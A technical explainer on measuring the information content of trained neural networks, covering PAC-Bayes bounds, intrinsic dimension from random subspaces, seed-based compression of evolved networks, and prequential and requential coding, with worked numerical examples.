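Centring the code on W₀ leaves out the bits needed to specify the random initial weights. If the code is instead centred on the origin with σ = 0.1, its prior is the normal distribution from which those weights were drawn, and the 721,000 bits are needed to specify one particular draw.

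The number of bits depends heavily on σ. Noise with σ = 0.1 is as large as the initial weights and ten times as large as the changes made by training, which may be too much for the network to keep working well. With σ = 0.01, the same distance converts to 100 times as many bits, or 721,000.

The two distributions can also differ in spread, which adds bits regardless of distance. If the code's spread is 0.1 but the receiver tolerates only 0.01, each weight needs an extra 2.6 bits even if training has not moved it, or 2.6 million bits for the whole network. Narrowing the code's spread to about 0.014, the best value in this case, reduces the total to 500,000 bits. A small distance therefore gives a short description only when the network also tolerates a fair amount of noise.

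### PAC-Bayes bounds

The same KL divergence appears in a guarantee on test error known as the PAC-Bayes bound, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Fix a distribution P over weights before looking at the data. Then draw m training examples and choose any distribution Q over weights. With probability at least 1 − δ,

test error of Q ≤ training error of Q + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(m/δ)) / (2(m − 1)) ).

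Both errors are averages over weights drawn from Q. If Q equals P, nothing has been fitted to the data, and the training error is a fair estimate of the test error. The more closely Q is tailored to the training examples, the larger its divergence from P and the weaker the guarantee. P may depend on W₀, because W₀ is drawn at random, independently of the data.

With 55,000 examples and δ = 0.025, a divergence of 5,000 nats adds about 21 percentage points to the training error. The 500,000 nats measured from the origin would add 213 points, which makes the bound vacuous.

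Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, turned this into a practical method. They trained ReLU networks to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, using 55,000 MNIST images. They then ran a second optimisation from the trained weights to find a normal distribution Q that gave a low bound, adjusting Q's centre and the noise on each weight so that weights with little influence could vary widely. P was a normal distribution centred on W₀, and they tuned its spread too. This required a small correction to the bound because P is supposed to be fixed in advance.

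| Network and labels | Weights | KL divergence | Bound on test error | Test error with random noise on the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of 600 units, true labels | 471,000 | 5,144 nats (7,400 bits) | 16.1% | 3.4% |
| Two hidden layers of 1,200 units, true labels | 2.4 million | 8,558 nats (12,300 bits) | 22.3% | 3.5% |
| One hidden layer of 600 units, random labels | 472,000 | 201,131 nats (290,000 bits) | Vacuous | 50.3% |

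As far as Dziugaite and Roy knew, these were the first meaningful bounds for networks with more weights than training examples. They used a tighter form of the inequality than the one above. The bounds were several times higher than the actual error. The larger network had five times as many weights but needed only about two-thirds more bits.

The code can be wasteful, as the random labels show. Listing 55,000 random binary labels takes 55,000 bits, while encoding the weights takes 290,000, and the noisy network still got 11% of those labels wrong. For the true labels, encoding the weights takes 7,400 bits, well below the 55,000 needed to list the labels, although a full description would also have to correct the 2.8% that the noisy network got wrong.

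Dziugaite and Roy centred P on W₀ because the order of the hidden units does not affect the function. An ideal calculation would treat all the orders as one network, but they found this computationally infeasible. Random initialisation gives each hidden unit its own starting point, and training is unlikely to swap many units. A distribution centred on W₀ therefore has the units in roughly the right order, and it gave much better bounds than one centred on the origin. Researchers have since derived PAC-Bayes bounds for large language models. For a model tuned from a pretrained one, the pretrained weights can take the place of W₀.

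### Rescaling, data and optimisers

Rescaling a ReLU unit, as in the earlier example, changes the distance but not the function. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, showed that a training procedure can have a similar effect. In a network that normalises its internal values, multiplying all the weights by a constant may not affect the output. For such networks, they proved that a run with a fixed learning rate and weight decay has an exact counterpart with an exponentially rising learning rate. Both runs start from the same weights and compute the same function at every step, but in the second run the weights become larger by a constant factor at each step. A factor of 1.0005 would make them about 150 times as large after 10,000 steps. In experiments on MNIST, test error hardly changed, while PAC-Bayes measures based on the size of the weights rose by several orders of magnitude.

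The bounds still hold because, as Dziugaite and Roy point out, the KL divergence between two distributions over functions is never larger than the divergence between the corresponding distributions over weights. The number of bits calculated from distance may be much too high, but it is still an upper limit for that distribution. A large distance is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned a lot, while a small distance, together with a high tolerance for noise, is good evidence that the network has a short description relative to W₀. Rescaling ReLU units does not affect the usual path norm, which is measured from the origin, but it does affect Lei and Xie's version because it changes how far a unit is from its fixed starting point.

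Distance also grows with the amount of data, because a larger dataset contains more to learn. This is compatible with more data usually improving generalisation, because the PAC-Bayes bound divides the divergence by m. If the distance grows at a rate between m^0.25 and m^0.4 and σ stays the same, the divergence grows at a rate between m^0.5 and m^0.8. This is slower than m, so the bound still gets tighter.

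The argument fails if distance grows faster than √m, and the choice of optimiser can cause this. Zhang and Louis tracked the distance divided by √m for a 121-layer image classifier trained on small pictures of clothing. With gradient descent plus momentum, the ratio fell steadily as they added data. With Adam at the same learning rate, it fell and then rose, although test accuracy was similar.

After another of their networks reached 100% training accuracy, its distance from initialisation levelled off under gradient descent with momentum but kept growing under Adam. A likely reason for the continued growth is that training can still lower the loss by making the scores larger, even when every answer is correct.

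Large comparisons of complexity measures have raised further doubts about measures based on the size of the weights. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained more than 10,000 image classifiers and examined 40 measures, including distance from initialisation. They varied seven settings, such as depth, width and batch size, and checked whether each measure correctly ranked the networks by the gap between training and test error when only one setting changed. Without this control, a measure can look good by accident. One that reflected only depth would have had an overall rank correlation of 0.36 with the gap, but only 0.11 in the controlled comparison.

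Many norm-based measures did worse than chance, rating the networks that generalised better as more complex. PAC-Bayes and other sharpness measures, which depend on how much the error rises when the weights change slightly, performed best overall. This fits the conversion to bits, which requires a value for σ as well as the distance.

Zhang and Louis studied how much a measure varies between networks that perform equally well. They compared runs with the same data and architecture whose test errors were within one percentage point of each other, but which differed in learning rate, optimiser, stopping rule or seed. In a typical pair, the distance from initialisation differed by a factor of 4.1 and the norm by a factor of 2.4. At a fixed σ, a 4.1-fold difference in distance corresponds to about a 17-fold difference in bits. A PAC-Bayes measure also varied more when centred on the initialisation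 (by a factor of 2.6) than when centred on the origin (by a factor of 1.7).

This difference may arise partly because the norm includes the initial weights, which have nearly the same length in every run. In the million-weight example, distances of 10 and 40 correspond to norms of 100.5 and 107.7. Zhang and Louis also acknowledge that a stable measure need not be accurate. The number of weights was their most stable measure because it never changes, but it contains no information about training.

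As the share of randomised labels grew, the measure centred on the initialisation rose steeply under Adam and mildly under gradient descent with momentum. The measure centred on the origin barely changed under gradient descent with momentum. It also gave almost the same values for MNIST, the clothing pictures and CIFAR-10, although the networks' test errors on the three datasets clearly differed.

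## Storing a trained network as a seed and a short list of changes

A full record of how training moved the weights takes one number per weight, even when the distance they moved is known. The file can be far shorter if the programmer limits the possible changes before training starts. One method restricts gradient descent to combinations of a few random directions, so the file needs only one number per direction. Another builds the network from random changes, each with its own seed. Both regenerate the initial weights from a seed, so the untrained network takes up almost no space.

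### Training in a random subspace

Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, introduced the first method. They wrote the weights of a network as

θ = θ₀ + Pz,

where θ₀ is the list of D initial weights, z is a list of d adjustable numbers, and P is a random matrix with D rows and d columns. Each column of P is a direction in which all the weights move together, and the matching entry of z sets how far they move.

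The program draws θ₀ and P from seeds and keeps them fixed. It sets every entry of z to zero, so training begins at the ordinary initialisation. At each step it calculates how the loss depends on z, changes z slightly, and recomputes all D weights from the formula. After training, the network can be rebuilt from two seeds and the d numbers in z. The untrained network can be rebuilt from the seeds alone, because z is zero.

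The intrinsic dimension is the smallest d at which this procedure finds a solution. Li and colleagues illustrated it with a problem that has 1,000 weights in ten groups of 100. The first group must add up to 1, the second to 2, and so on up to 10. In a random subspace with d directions, each group's sum is a linear function of z, so the problem becomes ten equations in d unknowns. These can be solved with ten unknowns but almost never with nine. The intrinsic dimension is therefore 10, and the weights can vary along the other 990 dimensions without breaking any of the ten conditions.

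A real network has no such clean set of conditions, so the experimenter must decide what counts as a solution. Li and colleagues chose 90% of the performance of a normally trained network. They had first tried requiring full performance, but tiny differences in accuracy then changed the result a great deal, and it could come close to D.

### The first measurements

For a fully connected MNIST network with 199,210 weights, the intrinsic dimension was about 750. The network's file shrinks from 793 kB to 3.2 kB, making it about 250 times smaller. This reduction depends on regenerating the matrix P from its seed, because P has about 149 million entries and would take about 600 MB to store.

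A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, needed only 290 numbers. Li and colleagues then scrambled the pixels of every image in the same way. This made no difference to the fully connected network, whose structure ignores which pixels are neighbours, but the convolutional network now needed 1,400 numbers (a summary table in their appendix gives 650). The dimension therefore depends on both the task and the architecture.

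They also trained 20 fully connected networks on MNIST, with one to five hidden layers of 50 to 400 units. The largest had 24 times as many weights as the smallest, but the intrinsic dimension varied only by a factor of 1.33, and some of that variation was probably noise. They interpret this to mean that nearly every extra weight adds a dimension to the set of solutions without changing the number of conditions a solution must satisfy.

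That result used the same target, 90% accuracy, for all 20 networks. The choice of target matters more on harder tasks. On CIFAR-10, across a 12-fold range of sizes, the dimensions of fully connected networks varied 1.5-fold with a shared target and 5-fold when each network had to reach 90% of its own best accuracy. Shoaib and Li (2026), in *Measuring trainable degrees of freedom in materials graph neural networks*, also measured each network against its own full performance. As they widened networks that predict the properties of materials, the required share of the weights could stay stable, in which case the number of dimensions rose with network size. A larger network that outperforms a smaller one may well need more numbers to do so.

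The number of dimensions needed can also depend on the amount of training data. One of Shoaib and Li's architectures, trained to predict an electronic property called the band gap, needed 40–50% of its dimensions with the full dataset of about 150,000 materials, about 20% with a quarter of the data, and at most 5% with a tenth. The networks trained on less data were also less accurate, so the standard they had to meet was lower.

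Li and colleagues also trained a network to memorise random labels for 50,000 MNIST images. This took about 190,000 numbers, or 3.8 per label. At 32 bits each, the numbers take up about 6 million bits, while a plain list of the labels takes 166,000. Storing the labels through the weights can therefore take about 37 times as many bits as listing them.

### Pendulums, walking and Pong

The same procedure works for reinforcement learning, with reward in place of accuracy. For three of their tasks, Li and colleagues used evolution strategies, an algorithm that tries many random changes to the current weights and moves towards the ones that earned the most reward. It doesn't need an exact gradient, and it can search over z as easily as over the full list of weights.

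| Task | Network and training method | Weights | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing an inverted pendulum | Fully connected, evolution strategies | 562 | 4 |
| Making a simulated humanoid walk | Fully connected, evolution strategies | 166,673 | 700 |
| Playing Atari Pong from pixels | Convolutional, evolution strategies | 1,005,974 | 6,000 |
| Classifying MNIST digits | Fully connected, gradient descent | 199,210 | 750 |
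| Classifying CIFAR-10 pictures | Convolutional, gradient descent | 62,006 | 2,900 |
| Classifying CIFAR-10 pictures | Fully connected, gradient descent | 656,810 | 9,000 |

By this measure, walking is about as hard as recognising digits, and Pong, a simple table-tennis game, is about as hard as CIFAR-10. One plausible reason is that the humanoid's network receives the body's positions, angles and speeds as numbers, whereas the Pong network also has to find the ball and paddles in the raw image.

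The comparison between Pong and CIFAR-10 is accurate only to an order of magnitude, and it depends on what counts as solving CIFAR-10. The convolutional network in the table reached 58% accuracy with ordinary training, and its 2,900 numbers give about 52%. Li and colleagues also tested a 20-layer residual network, a better design for images. It needed only 1,000 to 2,000 numbers to reach about 52%, but 20,000 to 50,000 to reach 90% of the accuracy it gets with ordinary training. So Pong is harder than CIFAR-10 if 52% accuracy is enough, but several times easier if the residual network has to reach the higher standard.

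The training algorithm may also matter. Li and colleagues trained a deep Q-network (DQN), which learns to predict the future reward of each possible action, on CartPole, a simpler simulation of the pendulum task. The dimension was 25, compared with 4 for the pendulum in the table, even though the pendulum's physics was more realistic. They suggested that evolution strategies, which they used for the pendulum, had made the problem simpler. But the networks also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the algorithm.

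### Why so few directions can be enough

Two flat surfaces in a space of D dimensions generally meet if their dimensions add up to at least D, as two planes in three-dimensional space meet in a line. If the good weights fill a surface of dimension D − 10, a random ten-dimensional subspace will meet it. Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues (2026) generalise this in *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, defining the intrinsic dimension of a set of weights as the smallest d for which a random d-dimensional plane meets the set with probability one.

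If the good weights all lie within some finite distance of the origin, a random plane always has some chance of missing them, so the definition, taken literally, makes the intrinsic dimension equal to the full number of weights. Practical measurements therefore have to accept a small chance of failure or a slightly higher loss.

The sets of good weights in real networks are also curved, and the initialisation may be near them or far away. Larsen, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *How many degrees of freedom do we need to train deep networks*, found that the chance of success jumps from almost 0 to almost 1 as d passes a threshold. They explained the threshold by how large the set of good weights looks from the initialisation, comparing this to how someone looking in a random direction at the night sky is more likely to see the moon if it is close.

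Their simplest case is a loss shaped like a bowl, steep in some directions and shallow in others. Let R be the distance from the initialisation to the bottom, and let rᵢ be how far one can move from the bottom in direction i before the loss exceeds the target. The threshold is then at most roughly

Σ R² / (R² + rᵢ²).

A steep direction, where rᵢ is much smaller than R, adds almost 1 to the sum, and a shallow one adds almost nothing. For a network with 1,000 weights, 100 steep directions where r = 0.1R and 900 shallow ones where r = 10R give a sum of about 108. A stricter target raises the threshold by making every rᵢ smaller, and starting closer to the bottom lowers the threshold.

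The formula leaves out the direction from the initialisation to the bottom of the bowl. In *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks*, Cheng, Eslamian and colleagues (2026) changed only that direction, keeping the bowl and the distance the same, and the threshold changed by a factor of up to 37. Two networks at the same distance from their initialisations can therefore need very different numbers of random directions.

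Larsen and colleagues also tried directions taken from training instead of random ones. They trained a network normally, extracted the main directions in which its weights had moved, and trained it again from the same start using only those directions. Between 20 and 60 were enough for full accuracy. This does not shorten the file, because no seed can regenerate the directions, and storing 20 of them takes 20 times as much space as storing the network itself.

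Training all the weights for a few steps before restricting them to random directions lowered the threshold but had a similar drawback. The new starting point is no longer a random draw, so the sender must either store it or give the receiver what it needs to repeat those steps.

### From numbers to bits

A count of numbers is not yet a description length, because each number can take anything from one bit to 32. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, shortened the list z by rounding every entry to one of L values, which they learned during training. They then used a code that gives common values shorter names. Its length is at most

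⌈d·H⌉ + L·(16 + ⌈log₂ d⌉) + 2 bits,

where H is the average information per entry. The middle term pays for the L values and their frequencies.

If the 750 numbers of the MNIST network could be rounded to eight values with H = 2.5 without reducing its accuracy, the total would be 1,875 + 208 + 2 = 2,085 bits, compared with 24,000 at full precision. Both figures exclude the seeds and the program, as before.

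Lotfi and colleagues used description lengths of this kind in place of the KL divergence in a PAC-Bayes bound. The bound on test error was 11.6% for all ten MNIST digits and 58.2% for CIFAR-10. The best earlier results they listed that also fixed the prior without looking at the data were 21.7% and 90.0%. They chose d to balance description length against training error, so the networks they used for the bounds are not the most accurate ones available.

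### A network made entirely of seeds

Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neuroevolution*, took the idea further and stored no trained numbers. They used a genetic algorithm to train networks of more than four million weights to play Atari games. The algorithm starts with 1,000 random networks, has each one play, and keeps the 20 with the highest scores as parents. To make a child, it copies a randomly chosen parent and adds a small random number to each weight. The best network passes unchanged into the next generation, and the cycle repeats.

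Each of these mutations comes from a seed. If τ₀ is the seed of the initial weights and τₙ the seed of the nth mutation, then

θ⁰ = φ(τ₀) and θⁿ = θⁿ⁻¹ + σ·ε(τₙ).

Here φ turns a seed into initial weights, ε turns a seed into a random change for every weight, and σ sets the size of the change (0.002 for the Atari games). The list τ₀, τ₁, …, τₙ reproduces the final network exactly.

Such and colleagues used seeds of 28 bits. A network with 500 mutations in its ancestry takes 501 × 28 bits, or about 1,750 bytes, while four million weights at 32 bits take 16 million bytes, about 9,000 times as much. Such and colleagues reported a compression of roughly 10,000-fold, with a range of 8,000 to 50,000 across their final Atari networks. The list's length depends only on the number of mutations, so a network with ten times as many weights but the same number of mutations would have a list of the same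 length. Recovering the network takes computing time because the receiver has to reconstruct it from its seeds, as Jackson and Daley (2019) point out in *Novelty Search for Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy Network Weights*, which reimplemented the method.

A seed needs fewer than 28 bits, because it only has to distinguish a child from the other children of the same parent. With 1,000 networks per generation, ten bits are enough. The list can then be seen as a series of choices, each among at most 1,000 candidates, which together contain everything the network has learned from the games.

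The humanoid task allows a rough comparison with the random-subspace method, since both groups used networks of about 167,000 weights. The genetic algorithm took about 1,500 generations of 12,500 networks each to produce one that walked well. Recording one choice per generation, at 14 bits each, takes at most about 21,000 bits. Li and colleagues' 700 numbers take 22,400 bits at full precision. The close match is probably a coincidence, because the two groups set different standards for success and rounding the 700 numbers would reduce their total.

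Some of the agents needed no mutations. Such and colleagues also ran a random search, which generates untrained networks and keeps the one that scores best. It beat the published scores of DQN on three of 13 games. In Frostbite, where the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes, one random network had a median score of 3,170 over 200 new episodes, against an average of 797 for DQN. The genetic algorithm did better than random search on every game, so mutation and selection did improve the scores.

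A single seed describes the Frostbite player completely, so its distance from initialisation is zero. But it differs from an ordinary untrained network because the search picked it for its score. Picking the best of N networks puts up to log₂ N bits of information into the choice of seed, or about 20 bits for a million candidates. A measure that leaves out the information in the initialisation would miss these few bits, so leaving it out is only safe when nobody has chosen the seed by looking at results.

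### Why gradient descent leaves no such list

The seed list works because every change was generated from a seed. Such and colleagues state that their method cannot compress arbitrary networks. A gradient step depends on the training examples and the current weights, so there is no reason to expect any seed to produce the same changes.

Searching for a seed that approximates a given gradient step would fail because the space is too large. There are about 268 million 28-bit seeds, but in four million dimensions, even the best of that many random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.003 with the step, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Almost all of the change would therefore be noise. Evolution strategies would also need more than a list of seeds. Each update averages thousands of seeded changes, weighted by how well they scored, so the file would have to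 include the scores.

Random-subspace training does use gradients, but it has a related limit. The intrinsic dimension of a network already trained in the ordinary way cannot be computed from its weights, because their change from initialisation does not lie in any random subspace chosen beforehand. Projecting the change onto 750 random directions in the 199,210-dimensional weight space would keep, on average, 0.4% of its squared length, or about 6% of its length. Getting the short file requires training again inside the subspace, which produces a different network that performs about as well. Intrinsic dimension therefore describes how easily a task can be learned from a given kind of initialisation, and gives little information about a particular set of trained weights.

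### How the early figures have held up

The dimension d, with a fixed number of bits per entry, gives an upper bound on the length of the shortest description. Li and colleagues said they did not know how tight this bound was, and the results with random labels show that it can be very loose. It is still tighter than a bound based on the network's full weight count, and often tighter than one based on the weight count of a smaller network. When Li and colleagues trained 1,000 small fully connected networks directly on MNIST, the subspace method usually matched them with fewer numbers. The advantage was smaller for convolutional networks.

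Cheng and colleagues measured how much the threshold depends on the procedure. For a small convolutional network, plain gradient descent with momentum needed 1.6 to 2 times as many dimensions as AdamW, a variant of Adam. The optimiser made no measurable difference for a tiny fully connected network. Varying the permitted excess loss over a 20-fold range changed the threshold by a factor of 1.3 to 2.6.

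The choice of baseline had a much larger effect. An 18-layer residual network with 11.2 million weights at first seemed to need only about 6,000 dimensions on CIFAR-10. Cheng and colleagues then trained the full network more carefully, which lowered the loss that the restricted network had to match. The restricted network did not reach this lower loss at any of the dimensions in their original experiment. In a separate comparison with both networks tuned equally, the restricted network matched the full one on test accuracy (90.3% against 90.0%), but it used 1,048,576 adjustable numbers, or 9.4% of the number of weights. That makes the file about 11 times smaller, compared with 250 times smaller on MNIST.

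Easy tasks can still be learned in very few dimensions. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) reports that small networks for solving physical equations reached the same loss when trained along only ten random directions as with full training, although they took longer. Starting from a network that already contains relevant knowledge also reduces the number of dimensions needed, which is why low-dimensional methods are now common for tuning pretrained language models.

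Later work has mostly changed the random directions. Lotfi and colleagues built P from much smaller random matrices, which made training far faster with almost no loss of accuracy. Cheng and colleagues regenerated P from a seed whenever the program needed it. On their smallest network, this cut the saved file from 45 MB to 0.01 MB with no clear effect on accuracy, but each pass through the data took about 60% longer. Gressmann and colleagues had found that a fixed set of directions can hinder training, so they drew new directions during training. Seeds can regenerate those directions too, but an exact record then needs a new list of numbers for every draw.

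None of these methods gives a short description of a network that has already been trained without restrictions. The sender can instead describe the training run that produced such a network, using a code whose length need not grow with the number of weights.

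## Codes that replay the training run

A receiver who can repeat the training run doesn't need a file of weights. If the sender and receiver already share the untrained network, the update rule and the seeds, the sender only has to transmit the data used in each update, so the code's length depends on the training data.

### Prequential coding

The older of these codes is the prequential code, whose name is short for "predictive sequential". It uses the network's own predictions to compress the training data:

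1. The sender and receiver both have the untrained network P₀, which gives a probability to every possible first batch of data. The sender encodes the actual batch, X₀, in log₂ 1/P₀(X₀) bits.
2. The receiver decodes the batch. Both sides train on it and arrive at the same network, P₁.
3. The sender encodes the next batch with P₁, both sides train again, and so on to the end of the run.

After T batches, the total length is

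L = Σ log₂ 1/P_t(X_t), for t from 0 to T − 1.

The receiver now has all the data and the trained network P_T, although the sender never transmitted any weights. L is the area under the curve of loss, in bits, against the amount of data. The sender encodes each batch before the network trains on it, so the curve shows loss on new data, and a network that generalises well from early on has a short code.

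For a classifier, the receiver can already have the images and need only the labels. Blier and Ollivier compressed the 60,000 MNIST labels to 4,100 bits in this way, with a network that reached 99.5% test accuracy. A plain list of the labels takes 199,000 bits, and a plain file of weights for a comparable network takes more than 8.6 million. For CIFAR-10, the code took 45,300 bits, compared with 166,000 for the list. The rerun of the million-weight network came to 198,000 bits with every label listed, but would take about 77,000 if that network learned as fast as Blier and Ollivier's CIFAR-10 network.

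The early batches take many bits to encode. One of Blier and Ollivier's larger networks began to predict CIFAR-10 labels better than uniform guessing after about 1,000 images, but its first predictions were so poor that the total code was longer than a plain list of the labels until about 5,000. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) points out that a complete description also has to include the learning algorithm. This adds a fixed number of bits.

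### Subtracting the data

The prequential code describes the network and the data together, and the data can account for nearly all of its length. Qiu and colleagues split the expected length into the entropy of the data, which even a perfect predictor could not reduce, and the KL divergence between the true distribution and the network's predictions, summed over the run. The entropy part keeps growing at the same rate after the network has stopped learning.

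The usual correction subtracts the length of the same data under the final network:

Σ [ log₂ 1/P_t(X_t) − log₂ 1/P_T(X_t) ].

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes this quantity as roughly the area between the loss curve and the final loss. It is zero for an untrained network. It stays small when the data are random, because the loss never falls, and when the data follow a trivial pattern, because the loss falls almost at once. It is high when the network keeps improving over a large amount of data.

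Researchers differ on what to subtract. Yang and colleagues use the final network's loss on the training labels. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) uses its loss on an equal number of test examples, to count only what carries over to new data. An older version uses the lowest loss that any network of the same architecture could reach, which is usually unknown.

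The choice between training loss and test loss matters most when a network memorises. Suppose a network learns 50,000 random labels in ten classes. Earlier labels don't help to predict later ones, so the prequential length is at least about 166,000 bits. Yang and colleagues' version subtracts the final loss on the training labels, which is close to zero, so the complexity is about 166,000 bits. On new random labels the network can only guess, so the version with test loss gives about zero, or a negative number if the network has become overconfident.

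None of these differences is the length of an actual message. The receiver decodes the data and gets the network as a by-product, and nobody can cut out a part of the message that would rebuild the network by itself. The case for subtracting rests on an identity for Kolmogorov complexity, which holds up to small terms:

K(network) = K(data and network) − K(data | network).

*From Entropy to Epiplexity*, by Finzi and colleagues, gives two reasons why the measured difference is not rigorous. The measured lengths are only upper bounds on the two terms on the right, so their difference may not be an upper bound on the true difference. If the true values are 1,000 and 400 bits and the measured lengths are 1,100 and 700, the estimate is 400 bits for a network whose complexity is 600. The identity also ignores running time, so a program of the estimated length, even if it exists, may take far longer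 to run than the training did.

Yang and colleagues proved a weaker guarantee. It concerns the distribution of trained weights that would result from repeating the training on the same inputs with every set of labels that could have occurred. A code suited to that distribution describes the trained weights, on average, in no more bits than the corrected prequential length. If training is itself random, this holds once the bits-back saving is counted. The theorem requires that the final network fit its training labels well and that its weights not come close to revealing all the labels. Nobody can check the second condition directly. Nobody can compute the distribution either, so the theorem shows that a short code exists without providing one.

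Yang and colleagues computed the corrected length for 540 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and found a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between training and test error, compared with 0.08 for a direct estimate of the information in the weights. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, three of 99 networks had a negative corrected length, which is impossible for a real code. All three had fit less than a quarter of their training labels.

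### Requential coding

Most of the information in a training set is about which particular examples it contains. Another sample from the same source would usually train an equally good network. Qiu and colleagues based requential coding on this observation. The sender doesn't transmit any existing dataset, and the receiver doesn't need the original network's training data.

The method uses two networks. The student, P_t, is the one that the code describes. The teacher, Q_t, is usually an ordinary network of the same design in the course of training on real data, and only the sender has it. Each step goes as follows:

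1. Using a shared seed, the sender and receiver can both generate the same numbered list of candidate batches from the student's own distribution.
2. The sender picks a candidate by a rule that makes the chosen batch a random sample from the teacher's distribution.
3. The sender transmits the number of that candidate, and the receiver regenerates the batch from it.
4. Both sides train the student on the batch.

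The second step uses relative entropy coding, a method for transmitting a random sample from one distribution, Q, with the help of another, P. Its simplest form is rejection sampling. The sender goes down the list and accepts a candidate x with probability Q(x) / (R·P(x)), where R is at least as large as the highest ratio of Q to P. For a single coin toss, suppose the student gives heads a probability of 0.5, the teacher gives it 0.9, and R is 1.8. The sender then accepts every head and, on average, one tail in nine. Since half of the candidates are heads, nine out of ten accepted tosses are heads on average, which matches the teacher's probability.

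The cost comes from how far down the list the sender has to go. If a batch is 1,000 times more likely under the teacher than under the student, the sender may have to look through about 1,000 candidates to find one like it, and a number of that size takes about 10 bits. In general the cost is about log₂ Q(x)/P(x), whose average over the teacher's samples is the KL divergence. Over the whole run, the length is therefore about

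Σ KL(Q_t ‖ P_t).

When the teacher and student predict the same distribution, the sender can accept the first candidate. Qiu and colleagues initialised both networks with the same seed in their experiments, so the divergence started at zero.

### A coin example

Suppose each batch is 1,000 coin tosses and the teacher always gives heads a probability of 0.9. The student's probability of heads starts at 0.5, rises to 0.7 after the first batch and reaches 0.9 after the second. The table gives average code lengths in bits, excluding overheads. For the prequential code, the tosses come from a real coin that lands heads nine times in ten.

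| Batch | Student's probability of heads | Prequential length | The data's own randomness | Requential length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 469 | 531 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 637 | 469 | 168 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 469 | 469 | 0 |
| Total | | 2,106 | 1,407 | 699 |

The second requential entry, for example, is 1,000 × [0.9·log₂(0.9/0.7) + 0.1·log₂(0.1/0.3)], or about 168. Both codes give the receiver a student that predicts heads with probability 0.9. About 1,400 of the prequential code's 2,100 bits record which tosses came up heads and which tails. If training continued for another 100 batches, the prequential code would grow by about 46,900 bits, while the requential code would grow only by its overheads.

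The corrected prequential length in this example is 2,106 − 1,407 = 699 bits, the same as the requential length, because the teacher never changes and the student ends up equal to it. Finzi and colleagues describe the correction as an approximation to requential coding with a fixed teacher.

The code is shorter when the teacher stays only slightly ahead of the student. If the teacher's probability were 0.7 for the first batch and 0.9 after that, and the student still moved to 0.7 and then 0.9, the first batch would take 119 bits and the total would be 287 bits. Real teachers also improve gradually. In the experiments in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, the corrected prequential length was typically several times the requential length, although the two mostly ranked datasets in a similar order.

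The overhead is at most 2·log₂(1 + KL) + 5.21 bits per message, or about 50 bits for the three batches. This is negligible when each message covers a large batch, but the sender then has too many candidates to search in practice, about 2⁵³¹ for the first batch of tosses. Sending ten tosses at a time would cut the search to about 40 candidates per message, but the overhead for the batch could reach about 1,050 bits, more than it takes to list the 1,000 tosses directly.

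Qiu and colleagues therefore calculated the length without sending anything. They drew each batch directly from the teacher, which gives the same distribution of training data, and added up the divergences. This takes about 2.33 times the computation of an ordinary training run. They also showed that the actual message would be close to the calculated length. For a language model with 100 million weights, they estimated that the difference would be below 1% with 99% probability.

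### Text, images and larger networks

Qiu and colleagues compared the codes on transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each had about 100 million weights and trained on 2 billion tokens, or small units of data. The tokens were characters of web text for one network, word pieces of web text for another, and pixels of small greyscale pictures for a third.

Per token, the requential code was 10 to 100 times shorter than the prequential code. The prequential total was larger than the plain file of weights (3.2 billion bits), so the code was useless for storing the network. The requential total was below 400 million bits, the size of the file with each weight rounded to four bits, and far below that for the character-level text and the pictures. Qiu and colleagues had generously assumed that this rounding (quantisation) would not harm the network. The corrected prequential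 length was also well above the requential one.

Two changes to the teacher shortened the code further. The first was to average the teacher's recent checkpoints, which removed noise that the student would otherwise have had to follow. The second was to reset the teacher from time to time to a copy of the student, then train it on real data until it regained its previous loss. The student's training is paused during this step, so it adds no bits to the code, but it uses extra data and computation. For the word-piece text, the teacher had up to 20 billion real tokens available.

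Language models are often trained with about 20 tokens per weight, which gives roughly the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. For models trained in this "compute-optimal" way, the requential code used about 1 bit per weight, or about a twentieth of a bit per training token. Larger models needed fewer bits per weight, and the decrease followed a power law when the smallest models were excluded.

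Qiu and colleagues trained word-piece models with between 14 million and 1 billion weights. Leaving out the smallest, they found that larger models needed fewer bits in total to reach the final loss of the smallest remaining model. The same was true of the character-level and image models, the largest of which had 247 million weights. Larger models learn more from each token, so they reach a given loss after fewer updates, and the sender has fewer choices to record. Combining the predictions of up to eight networks that shared a teacher also reduced the number of bits.

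By this measure, a large network can be simpler than a small one that performs equally well. Part of the difference may come from computation, because the code uses the student to generate the candidates, and a larger student is a more powerful compressor. Qiu and colleagues think it plausible that a small network's code would also shrink if a larger network helped encode its training data.

The length also depends on how much there is to learn from the data. After training on 5 billion tokens of uniformly random strings, a network had a very short code, so by this measure it differed little from its untrained state. Networks trained on pictures had much longer codes, and those trained on text had the longest. The requential length can therefore serve as an estimate of a dataset's epiplexity, the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from it.

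### Bounds on the test error of language models

A short description of a network limits how far its test loss can exceed its training loss, for the same reason as in the PAC-Bayes bound. This is hard to apply to language models because they can have hundreds of times more weights than training documents. Bounds that counted each document as one example therefore required compressing the models so heavily that they performed badly.

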